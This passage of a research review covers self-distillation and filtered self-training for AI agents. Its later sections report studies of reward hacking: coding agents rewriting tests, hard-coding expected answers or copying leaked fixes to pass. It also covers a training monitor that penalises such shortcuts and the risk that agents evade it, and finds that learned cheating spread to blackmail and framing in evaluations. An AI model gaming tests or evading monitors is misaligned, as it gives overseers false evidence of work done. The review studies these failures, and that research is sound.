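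OEL was six points ahead of filtered self-training after one round, but after three it was 22 points behind and well below the untrained model. OEL finished below its first-round score in all six combinations of model and test set, and SDPO did so in five. Stopping the experiment after the first round would have hidden these declines. Filtered self-training was steadier here but not reliably so, since it took the same model from 66.0% on TextCraft after the first round to 58.7% after the third.

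The researchers' explanation is that the student also becomes a worse teacher. After each round, the student becomes the teacher that scores the next round. Training targets only its behaviour without a summary, but the same weights also determine its behaviour with one. To measure this side effect, the researchers tested successive versions of the 4-billion-parameter model on the same 128 unfamiliar tasks, with and without a fixed summary for each task. One of ReSAIL's two remedies is called "retention".

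| Version | Without summary (%) | With summary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.6 | 49.2 |
| Round 1, no retention | 60.4 | 61.5 |
| Round 2, no retention | 58.9 | 52.6 |
| Round 3, no retention | 45.6 | 44.8 |
| Round 1, with retention | 57.3 | 58.9 |
| Round 2, with retention | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Round 3, with retention | 67.2 | 70.3 |

At first, seeing a summary raised the agent's success rate by about ten points. After one round, it raised the rate by only one point, as expected if the agent had learned most of what it could from the summaries. After two rounds without retention, seeing the summary lowered the rate by six points. The third round therefore trained the agent to imitate a less successful version of itself, and its success rate fell by another 13 points.

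However, the teacher's lead does not explain all of the agent's gains. With retention, the summary added less than two points after the first round, yet the agent gained six points in the second.

### What ReSAIL changes

ReSAIL's first remedy is to train only on the steps where the summary makes the most difference. For each step, it compares the copy's predictions with and without the summary:

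$$s=\frac1{|z|}\sum_k \mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid h,z_{<k}),\ \pi_T(\cdot\mid h,c,z_{<k})\big)$$

Here h is the history, c the summary and z the response at that step. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. On ALFWorld, ReSAIL keeps the top 5% of steps in each batch. If the 32 runs in a batch last about 20 turns each, that is 32 of 640 steps. ReSAIL averages the loss within each run before combining the runs, so that a run with many selected steps does not dominate.

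Retention, the second remedy, discourages changes in how the agent responds to summaries:

$$L=L_{\text{sel}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h,c)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid h,c)\big)\big]$$

L_sel is the distillation loss on the selected steps. The second term, weighted by λ, compares the student with the frozen copy on all steps when both have the summary. The student can therefore learn new behaviour without the summary while keeping its old behaviour when it has the summary.

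The researchers tested the parts separately by adding them to OEL. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks:

| Added to OEL | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1 | 46.1 | 38.5 |
| Selection | 61.5 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| Balancing between runs | 51.3 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Retention | 49.0 | 49.7 | 53.9 |
| Selection and balancing | 60.4 | 58.9 | 45.6 |
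| All three | 57.3 | 63.5 | 67.2 |

Selection makes the first round much more effective but does not prevent the later collapse. Retention prevents it, though it has little effect at first. The choice of steps matters as well as their number. With the other parts in place, training on the 5% of steps most affected by the summary brought the agent to 57.3% after one round, compared with 45.8% for a random 5% and 40.4% for the least affected 5%, which was barely above the untrained model.

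It is less certain that retention works by preserving the ability to teach. Jin and colleagues also tried an ordinary version that kept the student close to the copy when neither saw the summary. It reached 65.9% in the third round, against 67.2% for the version with summaries, a difference well within the noise. Slowing the model's drift may alone provide most of the benefit. When tested with summaries, the ordinary version scored 62.2% and the other 70.3%, a larger gap that could matter in later rounds.

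The standard deviations in *ReSAIL* come from three repeats of the evaluation, so they do not measure how much a second training run would differ. But a 37-point gap for OEL with the larger model, and improvements in all six settings for both methods, are unlikely to come from luck alone. The comparison with GRPO is weaker evidence because the researchers did not let GRPO learn from new attempts. To avoid further interaction with the environment, they rewarded it for reproducing actions from successful recorded runs.

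### Why did Experience Distillation keep improving?

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite pattern. Their agent's mean normalised score on six text-adventure games rose from 7.1 to 47.0 over five rounds.

Experience Distillation starts with several attempts at the same task, each made with the earlier attempts in context. A copy of the agent then receives a condensed version of this experience and, at each point in the recorded attempts, writes the decision it would now make. The student learns to write the same decision without the experience. The environment never carries out these new decisions, so the copy can produce many of them without further interaction.

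One round of self-distillation raised the agent's unaided solve rate on 749 software-engineering tasks from 5.3% to 51.4%. Before distillation, the agent solved 76.4% with the experience in context. Training directly on the recorded attempts gave only 8.0%, and proximal policy optimisation reached 17.7% with 9.6 times as many attempts as self-distillation.

Gou and colleagues tested the agent on the games it had practised, whereas ReSAIL's collapse appeared on unfamiliar tasks and on new instances of familiar ones. The agent attempted each of the six games four times per round, so remembering how to solve a particular game counted as progress. On 494 software tasks outside the training set, one round of Experience Distillation raised the success rate from 4.6% to 8.8%, a far smaller gain than the 46 points on the practised tasks.

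The copy also had a much larger lead. Experience in context added 71 points on the software tasks, and on six games it raised the score from 18.5 to 45.6. ReSAIL's summaries added about ten points before training. (The five-round experiment started from 7.1 instead of 18.5, so it probably used a different starting model or set of games.)

The third difference is that the copy writes decisions instead of only scoring the student's. Gou and colleagues compared the two approaches on two games with equal computation. Learning from the copy's decisions preserved 97% and 98% of the benefit of having the experience in context, while scoring the student's own attempts with a reverse divergence preserved 9% and 0.4%. They suggest that the student rarely reached the good decisions on its own. Scoring can raise the probability of a better next word without showing the student the rest of a plan it never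 begins.

Letting the copy write is not enough to prevent collapse, though. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, an adapted version of Experience Distillation scored 62.0%, 56.0% and 46.6% in successive rounds with the 8-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. Their version gave the copy a short summary of one run, while the original used several attempts that built on each other and often filled more than 80,000 tokens. The repeated games and the richer experience are therefore the most likely explanations for the original method's steady improvement. Running it for five rounds on new tasks would help show how much each contributes.

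### Ten methods compared with GRPO

Many researchers now combine a self-teacher with GRPO, hoping that the final reward will keep the teacher's advice in check. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) reports that papers on this combination have appeared about once every two days. It compares ten such methods with plain GRPO, using shared environments and evaluation procedures.

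The experiments covered models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop, a set of simulated science experiments called ScienceWorld, and questions that require searching. Testing 11 methods in four environments at three model sizes took 132 training runs and about 12,000 GPU hours. GRPO averaged 49.68 across the twelve settings. Only PCSD, with 54.26, and AgentOPSD, with 51.34, did better. PCSD adds a distillation loss to GRPO, while AgentOPSD uses the teacher's scores to adjust GRPO's advantages.

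No method was best in every setting. PCSD beat GRPO in six settings, lost in five and tied in one, and was never the best method. Another method, ICSD, beat GRPO in seven settings but averaged only 44.75, partly because its 4-billion-parameter WebShop agent ended with a success rate of zero.

A simple combination of GRPO and OPSD had the best WebShop results at all three model sizes, but the self-teacher cannot be the reason. Zhong and colleagues note that, in the implementation they followed, the gradient of the added loss does not depend on the teacher's scores. Some reported benefits of self-distillation may therefore come from other changes to training.

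Training was also much less stable than the final scores show. On ALFWorld, AgentOPSD's 4-billion-parameter agent reached 60.0% at step 35, stayed below 5% from step 45 to step 70, and finished at 79.3%. Nine of the 132 runs ended at least 20 points below their best earlier score.

This makes the small number of training runs a serious limitation. Zhong and colleagues evaluated every finished agent with eight random seeds but trained it only once per setting. PCSD's average lead of 4.58 points comes from a total of 55 points across twelve settings. GRPO scored 66% with the 4-billion-parameter model on WebShop, so if a second PCSD run there fell to zero, as ICSD's did, the lead would disappear. The comparison is good evidence against a large and dependable advantage for self-distillation, but it can't show which of these methods is best.

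PCSD and AgentOPSD also took 17% and 19% longer than GRPO on average. When Zhong and colleagues limited each method to the time GRPO had used, AgentOPSD's average on ALFWorld fell from 68.1% to 37.6%, below GRPO's 58.1%.

### Why extra information biases the teacher

One explanation starts with what the teacher's score measures. For a token y_n that the student wrote, the score is often

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y_n\mid h_n,c)}{\pi(y_n\mid h_n)}$$

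Robert and Qader describe this as the pointwise mutual information between the token and the extra information c. By Bayes' rule, it also measures how much the token raises the probability of c. Words that follow from a known solution score well. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" score badly because they are less likely when the model is given the solution. But the student works without the solution, and these words may be how it detects a mistake. In one study they review, this kind of training lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms.

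For an agent, the problem extends to actions. Suppose a potato is in one of four cupboards and the agent can look at a note saying which. The copy has read a summary of the run, so it goes straight to the right cupboard without looking at the note. An agent that learns to match the copy over many such tasks will open cupboards at random, even though reading the note would have worked every time. Robert and Qader conclude from similar findings in robotics that privileged information helps the student if it can reconstruct that information from what it sees when deployed, and harms the student otherwise.

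*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) found a direct sign of such leakage. After training, students referred to "the given solution" when they had received only a question.

The information can also change the teacher's predictions across too much of a run. Robert and Qader report that, in Kara and Ersoy's experiments, a reference solution changed these predictions even at tokens that were already correct. A critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones changed predictions mainly at the wrong steps, and it improved accuracy by 5.3 points over the reference solution. A separate critic model wrote the critique, so some of this gain may have depended on outside help in finding the mistakes.

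Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether the teacher's extra information has much effect in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*. In OPSD's mathematics experiments, the teacher used a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the student did not. Giving the teacher the reference solution barely changed its predictions, so the student seems mainly to have learned the thinking style.

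The same researchers found that SDPO's original programming test reused the training problems and held back only some of the test cases. They split the problems into separate training and test sets and trained each of three models four times. On new problems, GRPO raised the models' scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9. The repeated training runs make this stronger evidence than most comparisons in the field, although the experiment covers single answers rather than long agent runs.

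He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) report a more optimistic result in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*. They gave a programming model six kinds of context and found that the teacher's lead over the student before training predicted the student's final gain almost perfectly. Each point of lead corresponded to about 1.5 points of improvement. The relationship also held for a second model, but the reported p-value implies that this fit used only three data points.

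*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested 16 kinds of privileged information on three agent benchmarks and found that the teacher's performance did not reliably predict whether distillation would succeed. A better predictor was whether the information changed the teacher's predictions specifically at the student's mistakes. This seems the more relevant result for agents, because a summary that reveals an object's location can greatly improve the teacher's success rate without teaching the student how to find anything.

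A self-teacher sometimes has no advantage over its student. In *RetireOPD*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that an ALFWorld agent did not reliably do better with written skills in its context than without them. They first used rewards from the environment to train a separate teacher to use the skills. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that combined GRPO with this teacher reached 87.5%, compared with 72.7% with an untrained self-teacher. Even the better teacher eventually limited the student, so the researchers removed it once the two stopped getting closer and the student was nearly as successful, which raised the result to 89.8%.

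### Using outcomes to check the teacher

The size of a disagreement between teacher and student doesn't show whether the teacher is right. ReSAIL concentrates on the steps where the extra information changes the predictions most. *DemoPSD* (2026), by contrast, reduces the teacher's influence where it disagrees strongly with the student, on the grounds that the extra information has probably distorted the teacher's predictions. Both report improvements, though on different kinds of task.

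Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECOS*, let the outcomes of runs decide. Their agent makes eight attempts at a task, writes a reflection on each and combines these into a short text of advice, called a skill. The self-teacher is the same model with the skill in its context. Separately, ECOS estimates the advantage of each command by comparing commands that the agent gave after similar observations, much as GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state. It then multiplies the teacher's advice on that command by

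$$m=1+\mathrm{sign}(\bar d)\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\hat A}{0.5}\Big)$$

where d̄ is positive if the skill makes the command more probable, and Â is the command's estimated advantage. Suppose that the skill discourages opening a cupboard, but runs in which the agent opened it went well, so that Â is 0.5. The multiplier is 1 − 0.76, or 0.24, and the advice has only a quarter of its usual influence. If Â were −0.5, outcomes would support the advice and the multiplier would be 1.76. Where outcomes favour neither side, it is 1. ECOS can mute bad advice in this way but never reverse it.

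The same comparison trains the agent to give better advice. The agent earns a reward when its reflections and skills favour commands that led to better results. Without this reward, a mistaken lesson or unwanted habit could enter a skill, influence the next update and return in later skills.

On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, ECOS raised the average success rate over GRPO from 74.8% to 85.8% with a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 78.9% to 86.6% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers then removed parts of the method from the smaller model and tested it on familiar types of ALFWorld task and on WebShop:

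| Version | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.5 | 75.0 |
| No initial training on example reflections and skills | 82.1 | 69.5 |
| Teacher also scores the agent's reasoning | 89.9 | 52.3 |
| No use of outcomes to check or train the advice | 85.0 | 72.7 |

Outcome checks helped, but on WebShop the difference was only three of 128 tasks. Having the teacher score only the agent's commands mattered far more there. When the teacher also scored the agent's reasoning, the agent had to imitate arguments based on a skill it could not see. This is consistent with the explanations of bias from privileged information. The initial examples came from GPT-6.1 sol, an OpenAI model, so part of the agent's ability to teach itself came from another model.

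At the end of training, only 47% of the teacher's unadjusted influence agreed with the results of the runs on ALFWorld, and 53% on WebShop. The multiplier raised these shares to 57% and 74%. Some increase was almost inevitable, because the multiplier and the test of agreement both depend on the same rewards. The unadjusted figures may understate the teacher's quality, since good advice in a failed run counts as disagreement.

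Zhang and colleagues trained with a single random seed, and ECOS took about 30% longer than GRPO. ECOS ran for 150 updates, compared with 90 across ReSAIL's three rounds, and refreshed its teacher at every update without collapsing. But training also used GRPO's reward throughout, so the experiment does not show whether checking the teacher's advice prevented a collapse.

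## Audits of successful runs

A run can pass its tests and still have problems. The agent repairing the function that crashes on an empty column, for example, might make it return zero where the bug report asked for a missing value, and pass because the tests check only that nothing crashes. It might find the project's published fix online and copy it. Or it might fix the function correctly, but only after editing the wrong function and rereading the same file a dozen times. Filtered self-training rewards every step of all these runs equally, so it matters how common each problem is.

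### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often tests accept incorrect solutions. A language model received a bug report, the relevant tests and the beginning of the human programmers' fix (the reference fix). It wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the tests on these patches, and a program compared the behaviour of each passing patch with that of the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently.

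Of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 22.4% were hackable with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker and 57.8% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. An agent in training does not normally see the reference fix, and when the newer attacker could not see it either, the rate fell to 32.0%. Comparing patches with the reference fix was essential in this setting, because 31% of those that passed were the correct fix.

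These rates may be too high, since a patch can differ from the reference fix and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the three rates to 8.2%, 21.8% and 10.2%. The tasks also come from only two software projects.

Agents may not exploit the weaknesses that attacks reveal, so Rajan also checked runs that other researchers had released as training data because they passed their tests. In one set, SWE-smith, the audit covered 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference in a case described in the bug report, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. The corresponding shares of wrong fixes in two other sets were 5.4% (R2E-Gym) and 2.3% (Open-SWE-Traces). Some wrong patches checked for the test's inputs and returned the expected answers, while others fixed only part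 of the problem.

A thousand passing repairs might therefore include about 20 to 70 wrong ones. No person checked the models' judgements, and for SWE-smith the estimated share of wrong repairs ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how one combines their reviews.

Better tests would help, but they are difficult to write automatically. When Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the reference fix. Another check used a model to judge whether the new tests worked. Rajan could verify 61 of its approvals by running the code, and 30 of them were wrong. Running every new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch avoids these errors, and Rajan obtained working tests this way for 290 of 324 wrong patches found in SWE-smith. Even after engineers had spent 404 hours repairing the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2, 23 of 100 sampled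 tasks were still hackable.

### Which behaviours go with passing

Even a correct fix may have come from a shortcut. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team examined how its model Qwen-Turbo worked on software-repair tasks from its training data. An automated review checked each run's commands, file inspections, test executions, network access and edits for seven behaviours that can let a run pass without the intended debugging.

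| Behaviour | Share of runs (%) | Pass rate of these runs (%) | Correlation with passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32 | 72.34 | +0.054 |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.03 | 61.69 | +0.010 |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11 | 56.55 | −0.036 |
| Choosing a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.78 | 56.39 | −0.023 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 | −0.112 |
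| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.69 | 47.29 | −0.051 |
| Changing how the tests run | 8.25 | 41.47 | −0.113 |

The pass rate across all runs was 59.99%, and only the two behaviours that brought in outside information had higher rates. The team had removed later changes from the projects' histories, which probably explains why runs that searched those histories did not pass more often than average. It had also switched off network access, except for the tasks that needed it.

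The correlation between retrieving a solution and passing looks negligible, mainly because retrieval is rare. Runs that retrieved a solution passed about 13 percentage points more often than runs that did not, and outcome training acts on this difference. Retrieval occurred in 4.3% of all runs but in 5.2% of passing runs, so a model that imitated the passing runs perfectly would retrieve solutions slightly more often. If the pass rates stayed the same, ten rounds of this imitation would raise the share of runs with retrieval to 24%.

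By the same calculation, the share of training-set runs with code fitted to the visible tests would fall only from 30.0% to 25.8% after one round.

These correlations do not show that a behaviour caused the passes. Agents may look for existing solutions mostly when a task is hard, in which case retrieval helps more than the table suggests. Or solutions may be easiest to find for popular projects whose bugs are also easier to fix. The categories are also broad. One of the team's examples of changing the tests is an agent that added a separate test file to reproduce a bug, which programmers often do for good reasons.

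### Penalising shortcuts during training

The Qwen team then added a monitor to reinforcement learning. It checked each run for suspicious patterns, such as opening a page that showed the original fix, and penalised the tokens involved. Periodically, an automated reviewer read new runs, especially those that had succeeded or had triggered the monitor, and added any recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list.

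The team compared agents trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. It called a pass "clean" if the run did not trigger the monitor and "hacked" if it did. These are the average results, in per cent of all runs:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passes | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Hacked passes | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| All passes | 68.79 | 61.09 |
| Runs that triggered the monitor, passing or not | 37.76 | 1.31 |

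The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* attributes the improvement to both the monitor and a filter for task quality, but these figures compare only training with and without the monitor. The filter is an agent that checks whether a task's description is clear and whether its tests match the description. It is meant to remove tasks like one whose entire description was "do-while loop", or one whose test required a misspelled message. In a separate test on another version of Qwen-Turbo, the filter improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

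A more serious problem is that training penalised the agent for triggering the monitor, and the evaluation then measured success by how often the agent triggered it. The evaluation would therefore miss any learned shortcut that was not on the monitor's list. Updating the list reduces this risk, but the reviewer that finds new shortcuts could overlook the same ones as the monitor.

The total pass rate does not depend on the monitor, and it fell by 7.7 percentage points, so some of the earlier passes probably depended on shortcuts. However, most of the hacked passes that disappeared came back as clean ones. The agent may have been able to solve those tasks without shortcuts all along, or it may have found shortcuts the monitor missed.

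The agent also showed little sign of getting better at honest repair. Among runs that did not trigger the monitor, about 65% passed without monitored training and 61% with it. This comparison is imperfect because the agent trained without the monitor may have used shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, which would leave easier tasks among its clean runs. Testing both agents without network access or having people read a sample of the clean passes would give a fairer comparison.

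The training curves are better evidence that rewarding outcomes strengthens shortcuts. When the agent was trained without the monitor, clean passes fell sharply late in training while the overall pass rate stayed high. That agent had no incentive to evade the monitor, so its measured rate of clean passes is more trustworthy than that of the agent trained to avoid triggering the monitor.

### Honest passes with poor steps

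Many runs that break no rules are still poor examples to imitate. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) examined 1,000 runs by tool-using agents and found that successful and failed runs both contained correct and incorrect steps, though failed runs had a higher proportion of incorrect ones.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tried to separate good passing runs from poor ones in software repair. They labelled each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping, and combined several passing runs at the same task into a map of successful routes. Each run's score depended on how well it matched a map built from other runs, and on whether it moved forward in a sensible order or kept backtracking and retrying. Of 1,136 passing runs by eight models, they classed 20.2% as "Ideal", 69.1% as "Solid" and 10.7% as "Lucky". Lucky runs had problems such as repeated blind attempts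 or no verification, and made up 0.5% to 23.2% of passing runs, depending on the model.

These percentages depend on the cut-offs the researchers chose. The cut-off for Lucky runs came from a pilot study, where it best separated passing from failing runs, but the researchers applied it to a different score that includes ten points for passing. They chose the cut-off for Ideal runs by convention. The method can also penalise a sound but unusual approach that no other successful run used. The differences between models are more informative, because the researchers scored every model by the same rule. These differences suggest that a pass is a much better sign of good work from some models than from others.

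Poor steps in passing runs can harm a model trained on them. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a weaker student model begin each software repair and a stronger expert model take over at a random turn. They kept the runs that passed and trained the student on the expert's part. They also removed runs in which an agent repeated the same action three times in a row or ran at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Some tasks were easy enough that agents passed despite getting stuck in these loops.

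| Student | Before training (%) | Trained without repetitive runs (%) | Trained with repetitive runs (%) | Share of runs removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, SWE-bench Lite | 13.3 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 8.46 |
| 32 billion parameters, SWE-bench Verified | 31.2 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 3.63 |

When its training set included the repetitive runs, the smaller student did worse than before training, although every run in the set had passed. Lauffer and colleagues explain that a loop contributes many nearly identical actions, so it has an outsized influence on the update. The larger student's drop was 18 of 500 problems, so chance is a more plausible explanation there.

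When Lauffer and colleagues trained the larger student only on its own passing runs, with repetitive ones removed, its performance fell severely. On the mixed runs, it scored 40.0% when trained only on the expert's part, but 31.8%, almost its level before training, when trained on its own part as well. Neither choice made much difference to the smaller student. Pan and colleagues had seen a similar decline when they added an agent's own passing runs to runs by stronger models. Filtering for success and removing obvious loops are evidently not always enough to make a model's own runs safe to imitate.

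### Filtering by behaviour and by outcome

If passing runs can be poor examples, developers might do better to select runs by how the agent behaved. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared selection by behaviour with selection by outcome on a task in which the agent trains a small language model. The behaviour filter removed runs with known faults, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without examining what had gone wrong. The outcome filter removed runs in which the small model had not measurably improved.

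The researchers trained copies of a 35-billion-parameter agent on differently filtered data. On their scale, 0 means the small model did not improve and 100 means it matched its developer's own trained version.

| Training data | Score | Small model improved (of 12 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | – |
| Filtered by outcome | 26.13 | 8 |
| Filtered by behaviour | 30.66 | 7 |
| Filtered by both | 53.29 | 9 |

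Behaviour filtering scored slightly higher than outcome filtering but improved results in one fewer setting, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better alone. Combining them beat either one alone by a much larger margin. This gain cannot come from more data, because the two filters together keep no more runs than either does alone.

More than half of the combined filter's lead over behaviour filtering comes from one of the four target benchmarks, a test of function calling. Gao and colleagues do not give the sizes of the two sets made with only one filter, and twelve settings are few for results that vary this much. The runs came from stronger models, so this was ordinary distillation rather than self-distillation. The result fits the idea that each filter catches faults the other misses, but it needs repeating with an agent trained on its own runs.

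Stricter filtering also leaves less to learn from. In a separate experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, an evaluating agent chose 9,139 runs in which another model had written a whole program from a description. Training on these runs gave a score of 23.52, compared with 21.61 for the same number of randomly chosen runs. Training for longer on all 19,050 available runs gave 24.75, but that model's score had fluctuated between 21.15 and 24.75 during training, so none of these differences is very reliable.

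### What failed runs can still teach

Pass/fail grades can obscure good work in failed runs as well as bad work in successful ones. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs on a set of long programming tasks. In 84% of them, the agent broke no tests that had previously passed, and the median run passed 86% of the tests for the new behaviour. Grades may also be wrong. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

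In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping some failed runs. A failed run may show an agent ruling out an explanation, finding the real cause of a problem or recovering from an error, while a successful run may depend on a leaked answer. They had a language model read each run without being told its grade and keep those in which the agent responded sensibly to what it observed.

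This process kept 2,852 of 3,070 runs on tasks done at a computer's command line. The model that produced the runs passed only half of the time on a sample of 100 tasks. If that sample was typical, at least 46% of the runs kept for training had failed. Training on this set raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 41.6% to 55.8%. Evidently, a model can improve a lot even when a large share of its training runs failed. But Zou and colleagues varied the teacher, the student's size and the amount of data, and did not vary the filter, so the failed runs may have contributed little.

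Another option is to use failures to produce new successes. *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) started with 832 software tasks that a strong model had failed in all five attempts. An agent studied the failed runs and the reference fix, then wrote general advice on how to investigate such problems. A separate model rejected advice that gave away the fix. With the advice, the strong model solved over 26% of the tasks in five more attempts at each. *FailForge* then removed the advice from the passing runs, much as STaR removes its hints, and added the runs to the training data for a smaller model.

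The smaller model solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.6% after training only on the original passes. Five more attempts without advice led to 63.0%, so extra attempts alone don't explain the full gain. Hints about the specific bug led to 63.8%, even though they rescued more tasks than the general advice did. Lv and colleagues conclude that the number of rescued tasks is a poor measure of the data's value. A specific hint can let the agent skip searching for the bug, a skill the smaller model needs to learn.

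Agents can also learn from their own failures during reinforcement learning. In *FC-SWE* (2026), an agent that failed a repair tried again with the failed patch and the test feedback in its context. After this training, it repaired 19.0% of its failed first attempts on the second try, compared with 12.6% when second attempts in training lacked this information. Another version also rewarded the failed first attempt whenever the second succeeded, and the agent's success rate dropped midway through training before recovering. These results support giving the agent its failed attempts as context without rewarding them as successes.

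The Qwen team found that excluding bad work from training can also be harmful. It collected sessions in which professional programmers worked with a coding assistant, and had a model label the assistant's responses by how users reacted. Ordinary fine-tuning on all of the data scored an average of 41.8% on three versions of SWE-bench. Ignoring the responses with negative reactions lowered this to 37.2%, and discarding entire failed or abandoned sessions brought no significant gain.

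Reducing the weight of the negative responses to 0.8 raised the score to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, which is worse than ignoring them. This uneven pattern suggests that the results are noisy. A method that actively made the negative responses less probable did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all five benchmarks tested, including a rise from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Without users' reactions, filtered self-training would need another way to locate the mistakes to use this method.

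## Experiments on unwanted behaviour learned from filtered outputs

A filter that checks only the result will accept some runs in which the model cheated, and fine-tuning then trains the model on them. Even runs without cheating may show habits that the filter does not check for. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in small settings where they could tell exactly which outputs were honest.

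### A few cheats in the training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the test that checks the answer. It can rewrite both files, so it can solve the problem, change the target to something easier, or make the test accept any answer.

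The visible reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem, which a separate program checks by simple arithmetic. A run that earns the visible reward but not the true one counts as cheating. Training used only the visible reward and a small reward for correct formatting.

The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were cheats. They then fine-tuned several smaller models on this set and trained them further with GRPO on new problems.

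With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and the others got better at the game. When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned these others on the filtered solutions before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80–90% of runs at their peak, and their true success fell. But the cheating rate stayed near zero for Llama 3.1 8B and below 20% for two smaller models, so 1.2% is enough to cause cheating in some models but not all.

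Immediately after fine-tuning, the models hardly ever cheated, so testing them at that point would have given little warning. Reinforcement learning can only amplify cheating that occurs, but the arithmetic of GRPO suggests how even a rare habit could spread. If a model cheats in 1% of attempts, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts will contain a cheat. If the other seven attempts fail, the cheat gets an advantage of +0.875, or +2.65 after division by the standard deviation.

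To check that the cheats were responsible, the researchers removed them, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and true success reached about 78%, the highest of any version they tried.

The proportion of cheats seems to matter more than their number. In sets of 2,000 examples, 100 cheats (5%) were enough to raise Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate to about 80%. The same model's rate had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the larger set, which contained nearly twice as many cheats but many more honest solutions. For two other small models, 5% cheats led to cheating rates of about 19% and 40%, and higher proportions led to rates of 45–52%.

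The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, the share that a language model judged to be cheats rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. In the game, the model had overridden the test, but on HumanEval it typically cheated by writing the expected answers into the code. The judge's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

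Cheats are easy to remove in a game with an exact answer, but in software repair, developers usually have only the tests. Rajan's audits found that 2–7% of passing patches in three released datasets were wrong. Many were incomplete fixes rather than deliberate cheats, so the percentages are not directly comparable. *Countdown-Code* also covers only obvious cheating within a single turn, and its examples came from another model, so it tests distillation rather than self-training.

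Learning to cheat can change a model's other behaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions failed. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat. As the models learned to cheat, they scored worse on evaluations of wider misbehaviour, such as blackmail or framing a colleague for a violation. In a method called inoculation prompting, a line was added to the training prompt that described cheating as acceptable in this case. This prevented the wider change, though the models still cheated.

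Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the same message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, but it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with combined misalignment scores of 0.37–0.55 compared with 0.25–0.36. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from doing it.

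### Honest answers sampled with a dishonest prompt

In 2025, researchers tested whether a model could learn to cheat from honest solutions alone. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each had one wrong test case. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for the wrong one. With this prompt, the model cheated 28% of the time.

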